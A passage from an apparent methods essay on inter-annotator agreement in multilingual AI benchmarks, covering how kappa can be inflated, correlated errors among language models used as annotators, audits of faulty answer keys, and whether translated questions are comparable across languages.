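Dropping disputed questions can also raise kappa without any change in the labels. Suppose three annotators answer 100 four-option questions, using the options equally often. All three agree on 70 questions and split two to one on the other 30. Observed agreement is (70 + 30/3)/100 = 0.80, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.73. If the team then drops 24 of the disputed questions, observed agreement on the remaining 76 is (70 + 6/3)/76 = 0.947, and kappa is 0.93.

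The higher figure describes the labels on the 76 questions, but it is a poor prediction of how well three new annotators would agree on them. If the disagreements were careless slips that could have occurred on any question, the new annotators would disagree on about 30% of the 76, and kappa would fall back to 0.73. If the 24 dropped questions were ambiguous and the rest mostly clear, kappa would stay near 0.93. A new group of annotators is therefore a much better test of the final set than the labels the team used to select it.

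Annotators often disagree because a question is ambiguous, as happened in *XCOPA*. Removing ambiguous questions improves a benchmark, even though the kappa for the remaining questions no longer measures the original annotation process. But removing disputed questions can also make the benchmark easier and narrower, because some of them are merely difficult or have answers that vary between regions that share a language.

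In the extreme case, a team keeps only the questions on which all annotators agreed. Tabassum and colleagues did this for their Urdu exam questions, so a kappa for the final set would be exactly 1. They sensibly reported agreement from before they removed the disputed questions.

Smaller exclusions can be hard to see. The agreement table in *MPR-GUI* covers 2,156 items per language, as many as the published benchmark contains. Under the paper's guidelines, annotators had to revise or remove a question if two of them disagreed on the answer, so any questions they removed are missing from the table.

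Thellmann and colleagues also filtered questions by agreement, but not in the data they used to calculate their kappas. For each language, they removed 50 of the 2,850 translated questions they took from *Global MMLU* (45 of 2,746 for Norwegian) because the original annotators had agreed too little on the cultural labels.

### Discussion, adjudication and dropped annotators

There are other ways a team could raise kappa in the invented example. In the third row of the next table, the annotators discuss the 30 disputed questions, and on 24 of them the person in the minority switches to the majority's label. In the last row, one annotator was in the minority on 24 of the 30, and the team drops that person's labels.

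| What the team does | Questions | Annotators | Questions still disputed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first labels | 100 | 3 | 30 | 0.73 |
| Drops 24 disputed questions | 76 | 3 | 6 | 0.93 |
| Settles 24 disputes by discussion | 100 | 3 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Drops the annotator who dissented most | 100 | 2 | 6 | 0.92 |

Discussion may lead annotators to the right answer or the wrong one. In the invented check of the season question in Dar es Salaam, two annotators approved the wrong answer, D, and one rejected it. All three may reject D if the dissenter explains that January is hot there, but all three will approve it if the dissenter assumes that the others know better. Kappa rises by the same amount whether they all reject D or all approve it.

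Removing an annotator carries the same risk. Someone who often disagrees with the others may be careless, but may also be the only one who reads the language well or knows the region. A fairer rule would be set before labelling starts and would exclude people for something other than disagreement, such as wrong answers to questions with established solutions.

Discussing practice items before the real work is much less of a problem, and it helps annotators apply the instructions consistently. But the kappa then applies to annotators with that training, and new annotators who have only the written instructions may agree less.

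Practice can also lead a team to change the task. *Pushback in a Haystack* began with seven categories. After rounds in which annotators could see their disagreements immediately, the researchers merged some categories, partly because the distinctions were too fine to apply consistently. They dropped another, for responses that restate the user's claim, because they struggled to recognise restatements of technical material. They also left out responses that contradict a claim with technical facts but never say that it is wrong. These decisions were reasonable and the researchers report them openly, but the resulting kappas cover only the forms of pushback that people could agree on.

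Reviewing labels need not interfere with measuring agreement. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators recorded their first judgments before seeing a model's output, so those judgments could still be used to measure agreement. An expert later reviewed a set of items chosen mainly for disagreements, which improved the labels. In several cases, the model had found something that people had missed, such as that the Italian sentence "This doesn't look vegetarian!" belonged under "vegetarian".

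### Language models as annotators

Several language models can annotate questions cheaply and without seeing each other's answers, but they learn from overlapping data and often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

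The overlap was larger still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

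Shared mistakes can greatly increase kappa without changing accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 81% of the questions and kappa is 0.75. If they fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of them, they agree on 96% of the full set and kappa is 0.95. Real models don't fail on exactly the same questions, so the effect would usually be smaller.

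Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 people. The effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

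where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Three models with the same correlation would provide about 1.7, and no number of additional models could raise the total above 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models had an effective number of votes of only 2.67.

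Low agreement does not prove that annotators judge independently. Krippendorff's alpha for the nine models was 0.55, which is low by the usual standards, yet all nine were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced less than one such pair.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and a group with the best model from each company provided only 1.93 votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the answers barely helped either. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it may not apply to three annotators who trained together or used the same translation program.

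Newer models still have correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including several of the strongest available in June 2026, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. So even a good estimate of how often two models fail together can understate how often a whole group does. On two other sets of questions, the correlation between the errors of 15 models averaged 0.46 and 0.38, about the same as in Kohli's group.

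Disagreement between models can still help people decide what to check. In Kohli's main test, the majority answer was right on 91% of the unanimous pairs but on only 63% of those with any disagreement. A benchmark team could send disputed items to human annotators first, and give them a random sample of the unanimous ones to find mistakes the models share.

### Calculating agreement before a model reviews the labels

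When people and models work on the same labels, the order of the steps matters. Thellmann and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label thousands of questions as culturally sensitive or not, and needed human labels to check those labels. They also used GPT-5.2 to flag missing fields, inconsistent entries and possible errors in the human annotations, which the annotators could then reconsider.

Such a review can make annotations cleaner, but it gives all three annotators advice from the same source. Their revised labels would probably agree more with each other and with GPT-5.2. Thellmann and colleagues therefore used the labels from before the review both to calculate agreement and to test the model. GPT-5.2 matched the human majority on 90.6% of the 500 questions. If they had used the revised labels, the model's own advice could have raised that figure, much as GPT-4's score rose in the experiment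 by Schroeder and colleagues.

The project had produced several exports and saved versions, so to recover the early labels the researchers searched the archives for each annotator's earliest usable submission on each question. They found a complete set for all 15 annotators. They left 23 three-way ties about the type of knowledge unresolved rather than using the model to break them.

This safeguard protects against influence from the review, but not against earlier influences. For example, an annotator working alone online could have asked a chatbot for help, and the first submission would not reveal it. Other teams can apply the same safeguard more easily by saving a copy of every label before anyone discusses or reviews it. Comparing kappa for that copy with kappa for the final labels would show how much of the final agreement came from the review.

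## Agreement among annotators and the correctness of the answer key

Kappa is evidence that an answer key is correct only when combined with an assumption about how annotators make mistakes. A kappa of 0.9 implies an almost flawless key if their mistakes are independent, but the key could be wrong on a large part of the benchmark if they share mistakes. Even so, a benchmark maker who reports a kappa of 0.9 usually wants readers to conclude that the key is right. This mistake dates back to at least 1997, as Craggs and Wood (2005) quote a manual for labelling dialogue from that year that uses kappa to "assess labelling accuracy".

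### From kappa to accuracy

Suppose that annotators answer questions blind and that K answers are equally common. Each annotator is right with probability a, and mistakes fall evenly on the other K − 1 answers. The mistakes are also independent, so one annotator's error on a question makes an error by another no more likely. Two annotators then agree either because both are right or because both make the same mistake:

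P̄ = a² + (1 − a)²/(K − 1).

Since the answers are equally common, P_e is 1/K. Subtracting it leaves

P̄ − P_e = (Ka − 1)²/(K(K − 1)),

and dividing by 1 − P_e, which is (K − 1)/K, gives

κ = ((Ka − 1)/(K − 1))².

The fraction inside the square is an annotator's accuracy corrected for guessing. It is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If annotators do better than guessing, a reader can turn the formula round to estimate their accuracy from kappa:

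a = (1 + (K − 1)√κ)/K.

With four options and a kappa of 0.9, each annotator is right with probability a = (1 + 3 × 0.949)/4 = 0.96. At least two of three annotators are right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.996, so in a set of 1,000 questions, the majority would fail to give the correct answer on about four. On about three of those, the annotators would give three different answers, which would alert the team. The other one or two would get a wrong key without warning.

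| Kappa (four options) | Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 87.7% | 95.9% |
| 0.80 | 92.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.87 | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| 0.90 | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 99.9% |

The accuracy implied by kappa depends little on whether mistakes fall evenly on the wrong answers. If all the mistakes on each question fell on one wrong answer, a kappa of 0.9 would still imply an accuracy of about 96%.

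The row for 0.87 applies to *LaoBench*, whose questions have four options. If its three annotators made mistakes independently, each was right about 95% of the time, and the majority was right on all but three or four of the 500 sampled questions.

In a separate test of human accuracy in *LaoBench*, three Lao-native experts answered multiple-choice questions without tools. On average, their answers matched the key 97.3% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the subject. If their mistakes were independent, those rates would give a kappa of at least 0.93, somewhat above the reported 0.87. The two checks may have used different people, or the team may have drawn the 500 questions before it revised the ambiguous ones.

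The researchers take the experts' high scores as confirmation that the benchmark is valid. But the scores measure agreement with the answer key, so they would also be high if the experts and the question-writers shared false beliefs. Many of the questions come from Lao school textbooks, and an expert who learned from the same books could easily repeat an error in them.

### When annotators share a wrong answer

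Suppose three annotators answer 1,000 questions. They all give the right answer to 900 and the same wrong answer to the other 100. They never disagree, so kappa is 1, and the formula above would estimate their accuracy as 100%, but a key based on their answers would be wrong on 10% of the questions.

The labels alone cannot reveal errors that annotators share, because the table of counts used to compute kappa records how many annotators chose each option, but not which option is correct. Asking more questions, or hiring more annotators with the same false beliefs, would make the estimate of kappa more precise but would not expose those errors.

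With two labels, kappa can't distinguish annotators who are mostly right from annotators who are mostly wrong, even if their mistakes are independent. A kappa of 0.9 fits annotators who are right 97.4% of the time and those who are right 2.6% of the time equally well. The second group may have mixed up the codes for "valid" and "invalid", which is easy to rule out by looking at a few items.

A more realistic case mixes the two kinds of error. Let s be the share of questions on which all annotators give the same wrong answer, and let a be their accuracy on the rest, where mistakes are independent. If the answers are still equally common overall,

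κ = s + (1 − s)((Ka − 1)/(K − 1))².

The next table shows combinations that all give a kappa of 0.9 with three annotators and four options.

| Questions with a shared wrong answer | Unanimous answers | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.9% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 88.9% | 97.6% |
| 5% | 88.9% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| 20% | 88.9% | 79.5% |

The share of unanimous answers is the same in every row to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. The rows would visibly differ only in how often all three annotators choose different options, which would happen on about three questions in 1,000 in the first row and four in the last. No benchmark team could use its labels to tell these cases apart. Statistical models that estimate each annotator's accuracy have the same problem, because they also need an assumption about shared errors.

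*UrduMMLU* builds the key for its exam questions entirely from answers on which two annotators agreed. The number of wrong answers in that key depends heavily on whether the annotators made mistakes independently. If they did, the reported chance-corrected agreement of 0.866 would mean that only about 15 of the 14,459 agreed answers are wrong. If they shared a wrong answer on 3% of those questions, more than 400 would be wrong.

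Annotators can also get the same questions wrong without sharing a false belief, because some questions are too hard for all of them. If they all know the answers to the same 90% of four-option questions and guess on the rest, kappa is again exactly 0.9, but the majority is right on only 91.6%. The three annotators would give three different answers to about 38 questions in 1,000, compared with 3 in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent. Readers could spot this problem if the team reported how many questions received three different answers.

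### Where shared errors come from

Annotators who have never met can make the same mistake, even without a translation program or suggested answer to mislead them. The three Londoners in the invented season question all believed that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer. Question-writers have misconceptions too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many answer keys rest on a misreading of "constant-rate" and treat exponential processes, such as depreciation, as linear. In an invented example, a machine costs 20,000 dollars and loses value at a constant rate of 10% a year. The faulty method gives 16,000 dollars after two years, but taking 10% off the remaining value each year gives 16,200. Annotators who learned the same faulty method as the question-writer would approve 16,000.

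Other shared errors are answers that used to be correct. Doctors who trained at about the same time might well agree on a treatment that guidelines have since dropped. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models on medical questions, includes an audit of answer keys that separates "outdated" answers from "wrong" ones. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found a similar problem in machine-learning quizzes, where some questions relied on outdated knowledge.

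Annotators who consult the same flawed source can agree on a wrong answer. Gema and colleagues traced many faulty logic questions to one educational website. One key marked (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas are equivalent. For a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopian political parties in 2013, Our World in Data seemed to support the key, while a Transparency International survey conflicted with it. Annotators who all looked up the answer on Our World in Data would agree with each other and with the key.

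Annotators may also read an unclear instruction or question in the same way. Suppose the team in Dar es Salaam tells its annotators to choose "the expected answer" to the season question. All three might take this to mean the answer a British examiner expects, and choose D. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a magnetic system that leaves out a convention needed to calculate its energy. Two possible conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. Physicists from the same department would probably assume the same convention without noticing that the question omits it.

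### What auditors found when they checked answer keys

The surest way to find shared errors is to have qualified people solve the questions again and check the answers against good sources. To create *MMLU-Redux*, Gema and colleagues had 14 experts re-annotate 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could find it. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors, and 33 of those had the wrong answer in the key.

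More recent audits cover harder or more specialised benchmarks. *SALUS* (2026) includes a manual review of tasks from BIRD, which tests whether models can turn plain-language questions into database queries. Ansari and colleagues recruited physics professors and graduate researchers to check six physics benchmarks, assigning each problem to someone who knew the subfield. One of the six was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The audit in *From Small to Large* used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer then tried to defend each flagged key, and the flag counted only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

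| Audit | Items examined | Selection | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues, MMLU | 5,700 | Random within each subject | 6.5% (estimate for all of MMLU) |
| *SALUS*, BIRD | 200 | Random | 68 (34%) |
| Ansari and colleagues, CMT-Benchmark | 50 | Whole benchmark | 30 (60%) |
| Ansari and colleagues, HLE physics | 98 | Questions GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to get wrong | 86 (88%) |
| *From Small to Large*, medicine | 552 | Questions on which leading models disagreed or all models failed | 125 (23%) |
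| *From Small to Large*, medicine | 60 | Random among questions all models solved | 0 |

These rates are not comparable, mainly because of how the auditors selected the items. Only the first three rows are much use for judging a whole benchmark. The error rate for BIRD, based on 200 random tasks, has a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 41%. The 88% for HLE physics applies only to questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. If all the other questions were sound, the rate for the full set of 202 would be 43%.

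Checking only the questions that models miss saves experts a great deal of time, but it cannot find a wrong answer in the key when the models give the same wrong answer. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, acknowledges this limit in its audit of 15 Arabic benchmark sets, which could not detect faults in questions that all the selected models answered correctly. The medical audit's result of 0 faults in 60 questions is only mildly reassuring, because the auditor was itself a language model and may have shared the other models' errors. Even if the auditor were perfect, finding no faults in 60 questions would not rule out an error rate of almost 5%.

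"Faulty" also covers problems other than wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues count questions with missing assumptions as faulty. Most of the 30 faulty items in CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter theory, became usable after a repair. In the Arabic audit, at least two of the model judges identified an incorrect answer as the fault in about half of the removed items. Some of the rest were ambiguous or had several correct options. Translation can also cause such faults by changing which answer is correct.

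Several audits of HLE have produced quite different results. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, checked the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. It found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of HLE's makers, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

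In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models tried to reproduce the answer, and in-house experts made the final decision. They kept 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised items had only a faulty explanation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong keys. Among the mathematics items that failed the first check, 36.8% had an invalid answer.

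HLE's high error rate results partly from how its makers chose the questions. They rejected any question that leading models could already answer, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter. It removes easy questions but tends to keep those with wrong keys, because a model that finds the true answer appears to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong key and that models can solve 80% of the questions. Then 190 of the 950 sound questions survive. If all 50 faulty ones also survive, the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such cases, but The Decoder reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

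None of these audits seems to have covered a benchmark whose makers had reported a kappa near 0.9 for the answer key. Gema and colleagues describe MMLU's annotation procedure as under-documented. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the main article on HLE, describes one to three expert reviews per question in the first round but gives no agreement coefficient. The audits therefore don't refute the estimate that a kappa of 0.9 with independent mistakes leaves only 0.4% of questions without a correct majority. They show that errors are common in keys taken from exams, websites or individual experts. The error rate is still unknown for keys based on the blind answers of three people with high agreement, and an audit of such a benchmark would be very useful.

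Some evidence suggests that the problem is milder in Arabic. *Jais 3* reports that, according to the ArabicMMLU team, incorrect keys limit the achievable score on this large set of Arabic exam-style questions to about 96%. An error rate of 4% would still be about ten times the rate expected from a kappa of 0.9 if annotators made mistakes independently.

Auditors can also be wrong. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check five of the most error-prone subjects and measured their agreement on whether each question contained an error. Cohen's kappa was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. A different panel might have flagged a noticeably different set of virology questions. Even so, an auditor who traces a question to its source has evidence that a blind annotator lacks. A second review without new evidence may help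 less. Of the 68 faulty BIRD tasks in the *SALUS* sample, 47 were still unchanged after BIRD's own team had reviewed and updated the benchmark.

### Random errors and systematic errors

The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this by simulating how researchers train a program on human labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one observable feature and one of five true labels. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000. Because the data were artificial, they could score the network against both the corrupted labels and the true ones.

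They repeated this for eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label, and for 200 levels of annotator error, with kappas from 0 to 1. In one version, the annotator made random mistakes. These had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappas, because they contained no pattern to learn. The network's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, since some of its correct answers were counted as wrong.

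In the other version, the annotator overused the rarest label. The network learned this habit along with the real pattern, and was scored as correct when it repeated the annotator's mistakes. Below a certain kappa, its measured accuracy was therefore higher than its true accuracy. This threshold was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly. When the relationship was moderate or strong, scores were already inflated at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, which many researchers consider tolerable. When it was weak, inflation could begin above 0.8.

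A kappa of 0.8 can therefore be too low for one dataset and higher than necessary for another. The simulation has only one feature and one kind of systematic error, so its exact thresholds don't carry over to benchmarks. Benchmark makers also use labels to score models rather than train them, but the same distinction applies to scoring, as an invented example with 1,000 questions shows.

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. Two models each answer 855 of the other 950 correctly. On the 50, model A gives the correct answers, and model B gives the same wrong answers as the key because both reflect a popular misconception.

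| | True accuracy | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Model B | 85.5% | 90.5% |

The benchmark puts the worse model ahead by five points. Random errors would distort the ranking much less. If a share e of the keys on four-option questions is wrong at random, the expected gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 4e/3. With 5% of the keys wrong, a two-point lead shrinks to about 1.9 points.

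HLE's errors seem to have behaved more like random errors. When Zhai and colleagues retested seven models on the revised benchmark, every score rose by 8 to 12 percentage points, and no model overtook another. This may again be due to how HLE's makers selected questions, since they would have removed any question on which a model matched a wrong key. Errors that preserve the ranking can still make a score badly misleading. On the physics questions, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after they corrected the grading and dropped the faulty items.

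The evidence from MMLU is mixed. Gema and colleagues found that one version of Llama 3.1 moved from 16th to first place in virology when they excluded the faulty questions. But only 43 questions were left, and a single question separated first place from fifth, so much of the change could be luck. Their results for law and formal logic are more worrying, because some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the answer key, in which case they were marked correct for repeating its errors.

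Reidsma and Carletta advise researchers to look for patterns in the items on which annotators disagree. If the disagreements are random, one annotator's labels on those items should not correlate with the other's. A correlation suggests a systematic difference, such as one annotator regularly labeling rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions. They warn that the test can miss patterns, particularly in small samples. It also cannot find errors that both annotators share, because the annotators agree on those items.

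## Whether a question is the same question in every language

Correct answer keys in every language do not make scores comparable, because a question can be harder in one language than in another. Each language's kappa compares only that language's annotators with each other, so no Thai annotator is compared with a French one. Kappas of 0.9 for both the Thai and French versions are therefore no evidence that the two versions are the same question.

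Two versions of a question can test different things without anyone having made a mistake. In an invented example, a French item asks which organ *l'hépatite* mainly affects, with the kidneys, liver, stomach and lungs as options. The French word for liver, *foie*, doesn't resemble *hépatite*, so a reader has to know the answer. The usual Thai name for hepatitis is *rok tap akseop*, literally "liver inflammation disease", so the Thai question contains its own answer and tests little more than reading, rather than the medical knowledge the French item requires. Yet the translation is fluent and faithful, the key is right in both languages, and three annotators in Paris and three in Bangkok all choose the liver.

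A few items like this can distort a comparison. Suppose 10 of 100 questions give away the answer in Thai, and a model can answer 60 of the 100 correctly without this help, including 6 of those 10. Ignoring lucky guesses, it scores 60% in French and 64% in Thai, and a reader might conclude that it works slightly better in Thai.

### Audits of single languages

Faulty items also make languages hard to compare, especially if one language has more of them than another. Cengiz, Sever and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages*, audited 17 widely used Turkish datasets, some translated and some collected in Turkish. They drew 100 random items from each, and three annotators from a group of 31 judged every item on six criteria: a correct answer, grammar, coherence, fluency and clarity, technical terms, and fit with life in Turkey. An item that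 used gallons, for example, would fail the last one. A dataset passed a criterion if at least 90% of its items passed by majority vote.

Five of the 17 datasets passed all six criteria, ten passed some and two passed none. Cengiz and colleagues write that 85% of the criteria were not satisfied. This seems to mean that, on five of the six criteria, too few datasets passed, not that 85% of the individual checks failed.

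The rule is strict for samples of 100. If 93% of a dataset's items were acceptable on each criterion, and the criteria were independent, sampling error alone would make the dataset fail at least one criterion more than 40% of the time.

Whether a dataset was translated did not reliably predict its quality. MMLU-Pro-TR, a machine translation, with some human oversight, of a harder version of MMLU, passed every check. The two datasets that passed none came from the Turkish edition of wikiHow, a website of how-to guides. But judgments of cultural fit depended heavily on whether people or language models made them. On the MMLU-Pro-TR items, the majority judgment of three language models matched the human majority only 16% of the time.

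Cengiz and colleagues measured agreement with a "robust" version of Fleiss' kappa, which shuffles the category counts within each item. With two labels, this makes both labels about equally common, so the result is close to PABAK. They accepted any value above 0.2, and 99 of their 102 values passed. That threshold is very low, since annotators who each approved a random 90% of the items would reach about 0.64.

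*Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Chalamalasetti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues, 2025) shows how much faulty questions can affect a comparison of languages. It examined the French and Telugu parts of INCLUDE, a benchmark of exam questions collected in each language. Two native speakers per language looked for questions that were wrong, unanswerable or in the wrong language. The researchers then tested ten models on the original and cleaned sets. The table shows results for three of the models.

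| | French | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before and after cleaning | 419 → 327 | 548 → 286 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% → 88.4% | 63.1% → 66.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.1% → 77.1% | 49.8% → 59.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2% → 71.3% | 33.6% → 34.4% |

Cleaning the data widened the gap between GPT-4o's French score and its lower Telugu score from 16 to 22 points, but narrowed Llama's gap from 22 to 18.

The cleaned sets are not directly comparable either. The researchers removed a Telugu question if either annotator objected, but a French one only if both did. About three quarters of the removed Telugu questions were wholly or partly in English, while the problems in French were mostly missing information, wrong answers or more than one right answer. One French question asked how fast someone was allowed to drive eight months after getting a licence, without naming the country.

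The published scores imply that GPT-4o matched the answer key on about 60% of the removed Telugu questions but 46% of the removed French ones. This makes sense because a model can answer a sound question in English, but its answer doesn't show how well it knows Telugu.

Chalamalasetti and colleagues repeated the exercise on 500 Telugu questions from MILU, a benchmark for Indian languages. They kept 77% of the questions, and scores changed by −1.7 to +4.4 points. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) later introduced a corrected version of MILU and found that cleaning changed scores most in the languages whose questions had the most faults. Score differences between languages on the original MILU therefore partly reflected how many faulty questions each language had.

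Icelandic benchmarks had far worse translations than the Turkish audit found in MMLU-Pro-TR. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of the sampled questions in an Icelandic translation of MMLU were valid, although the sample was small and agreement between annotators was questionable. For ARC, a set of school science questions, annotators found no fault with 20% of the items in a machine translation and 55% in a version adapted for Iceland.

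All of these audits judged each item within its own language, so none would have caught the hepatitis question, which is a good question in both French and Thai.

### Setting culturally sensitive questions apart

*Global MMLU* tries to make languages more comparable by separating questions that depend on a particular culture or place from those that don't. Singh and colleagues found that 28% of the 2,850 annotated questions depended on a culture or place, and that 84.9% of the geographic references were to North America or Europe. A low score on these questions in Swahili may therefore mean that a model knows little about the United States, which is not what most users of a Swahili benchmark want to measure.

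Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the full annotated set, then separately on the sensitive and "culturally agnostic" questions. On average across languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the agnostic ones.

Factors other than culture could explain much of this difference. Agnostic questions make up about 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The sensitive set is smaller, so chance affects its ranking more, and it covers different subjects. Science, technology and mathematics account for a third of the full set but only about 3% of the sensitive questions. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic questions from the same subjects.

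Reporting the two scores separately still lets readers see whether a model's advantage comes mainly from questions about American law and history. But a question labelled "agnostic" may still be harder in some languages than in others. The annotators read only the English questions, so they would have had no reason to mark the hepatitis item as sensitive.

### Translated MMLU against native benchmarks

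Comparing whole benchmarks avoids judging items one by one. If a translated benchmark measures much the same thing as one originally written in the language, the two should rank models similarly. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues tested this with 29 models and seven pairs of benchmarks. Each pair consisted of a benchmark originally written in a language and a DeepL translation of MMLU into that language.

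They measured rank agreement with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means that roughly 22 pairs are in opposite orders, and a τ of 0.51 means that roughly 100 are.

| Native benchmark | Rank agreement τ (95% interval) | Top five models shared | Extra variation explained | Evidence |
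|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov, Swedish exams | 0.89 (0.78 to 0.96) | 5 | 12.8% | robust |
| Exam-ET, Estonian school exams | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.96) | 5 | 2.4% | robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.93) | 5 | 7.6% | robust |
| NRK-Quiz, Norwegian | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.92) | 4 | 4.1% | robust |
| DanishCitizenTest | 0.82 (0.73 to 0.90) | 3 | 0.9% | marginal |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 (0.58 to 0.83) | 3 | 5.9% | marginal |
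| SwedishFacts | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.74) | 3 | 3.5% | null |

High rank agreement is easier to reach when the models vary widely in size. These models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and almost any benchmark will put most of the large ones above most of the small ones. The Danish test has a τ of 0.82 but shares only three of its top five models with translated MMLU. Someone choosing among the best models would care more about that overlap than about τ.

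Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once size and general ability in the language are known. They measured that ability with Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark available in all five languages. For each pairing, they fitted two equations:

native score = a + b₁ log(size) + b₂ (Belebele score)

native score = a + b₁ log(size) + b₂ (Belebele score) + b₃ (translated MMLU score)

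The fourth column of the table shows how much more of the variation in native scores the second equation explains than the first. The figure is small for the Estonian school exams partly because the first equation already explains 95.4% of the variation.

The researchers called the evidence robust if it met three conditions. The improvement had to be statistically significant, the 95% interval for b₃ had to exclude zero, and the result had to hold after leaving out each of 17 model families in turn. Four pairings met all three. Two were marginal because their improvement was significant but they failed another condition. For SwedishFacts, the improvement was not significant.

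MMLU is a poor substitute for SwedishFacts. This could be because SwedishFacts covers Swedish people and events, because models write their own answers instead of choosing an option, or both. No other native benchmark uses this open-ended format. DanishCitizenTest offers a partial comparison, since it has almost as much local content but uses multiple choice. Its rank agreement is much higher, though the translated score still adds little. Separating the two causes would require a multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts or an open-ended benchmark without local content.

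A translated benchmark can still be useful when its questions have local content. By majority vote, 75 of the 100 sampled Norwegian quiz questions were culturally sensitive, yet the evidence for pairing the quiz with MMLU was robust. Models that know more of the material in MMLU may also tend to know more about Norway.

Rank agreement within each language does not help in comparing one language with another. If poor translation lowered every model's Estonian score by five points and left the Swedish scores unchanged, the rankings in both languages would stay the same, but every model would look worse in Estonian than it should.

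### Bilingual judges and back-translation

The most direct check is to ask people who know both languages to compare the two versions. For *IndicDBBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn questions in Indian languages into database queries, two native speakers marked each translated question "Same" or "Different", and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.77 across languages. These values are lower than many in benchmark papers, but they are better evidence of equivalence than a kappa of 0.9 for answers within one language, because each label compares the two versions.

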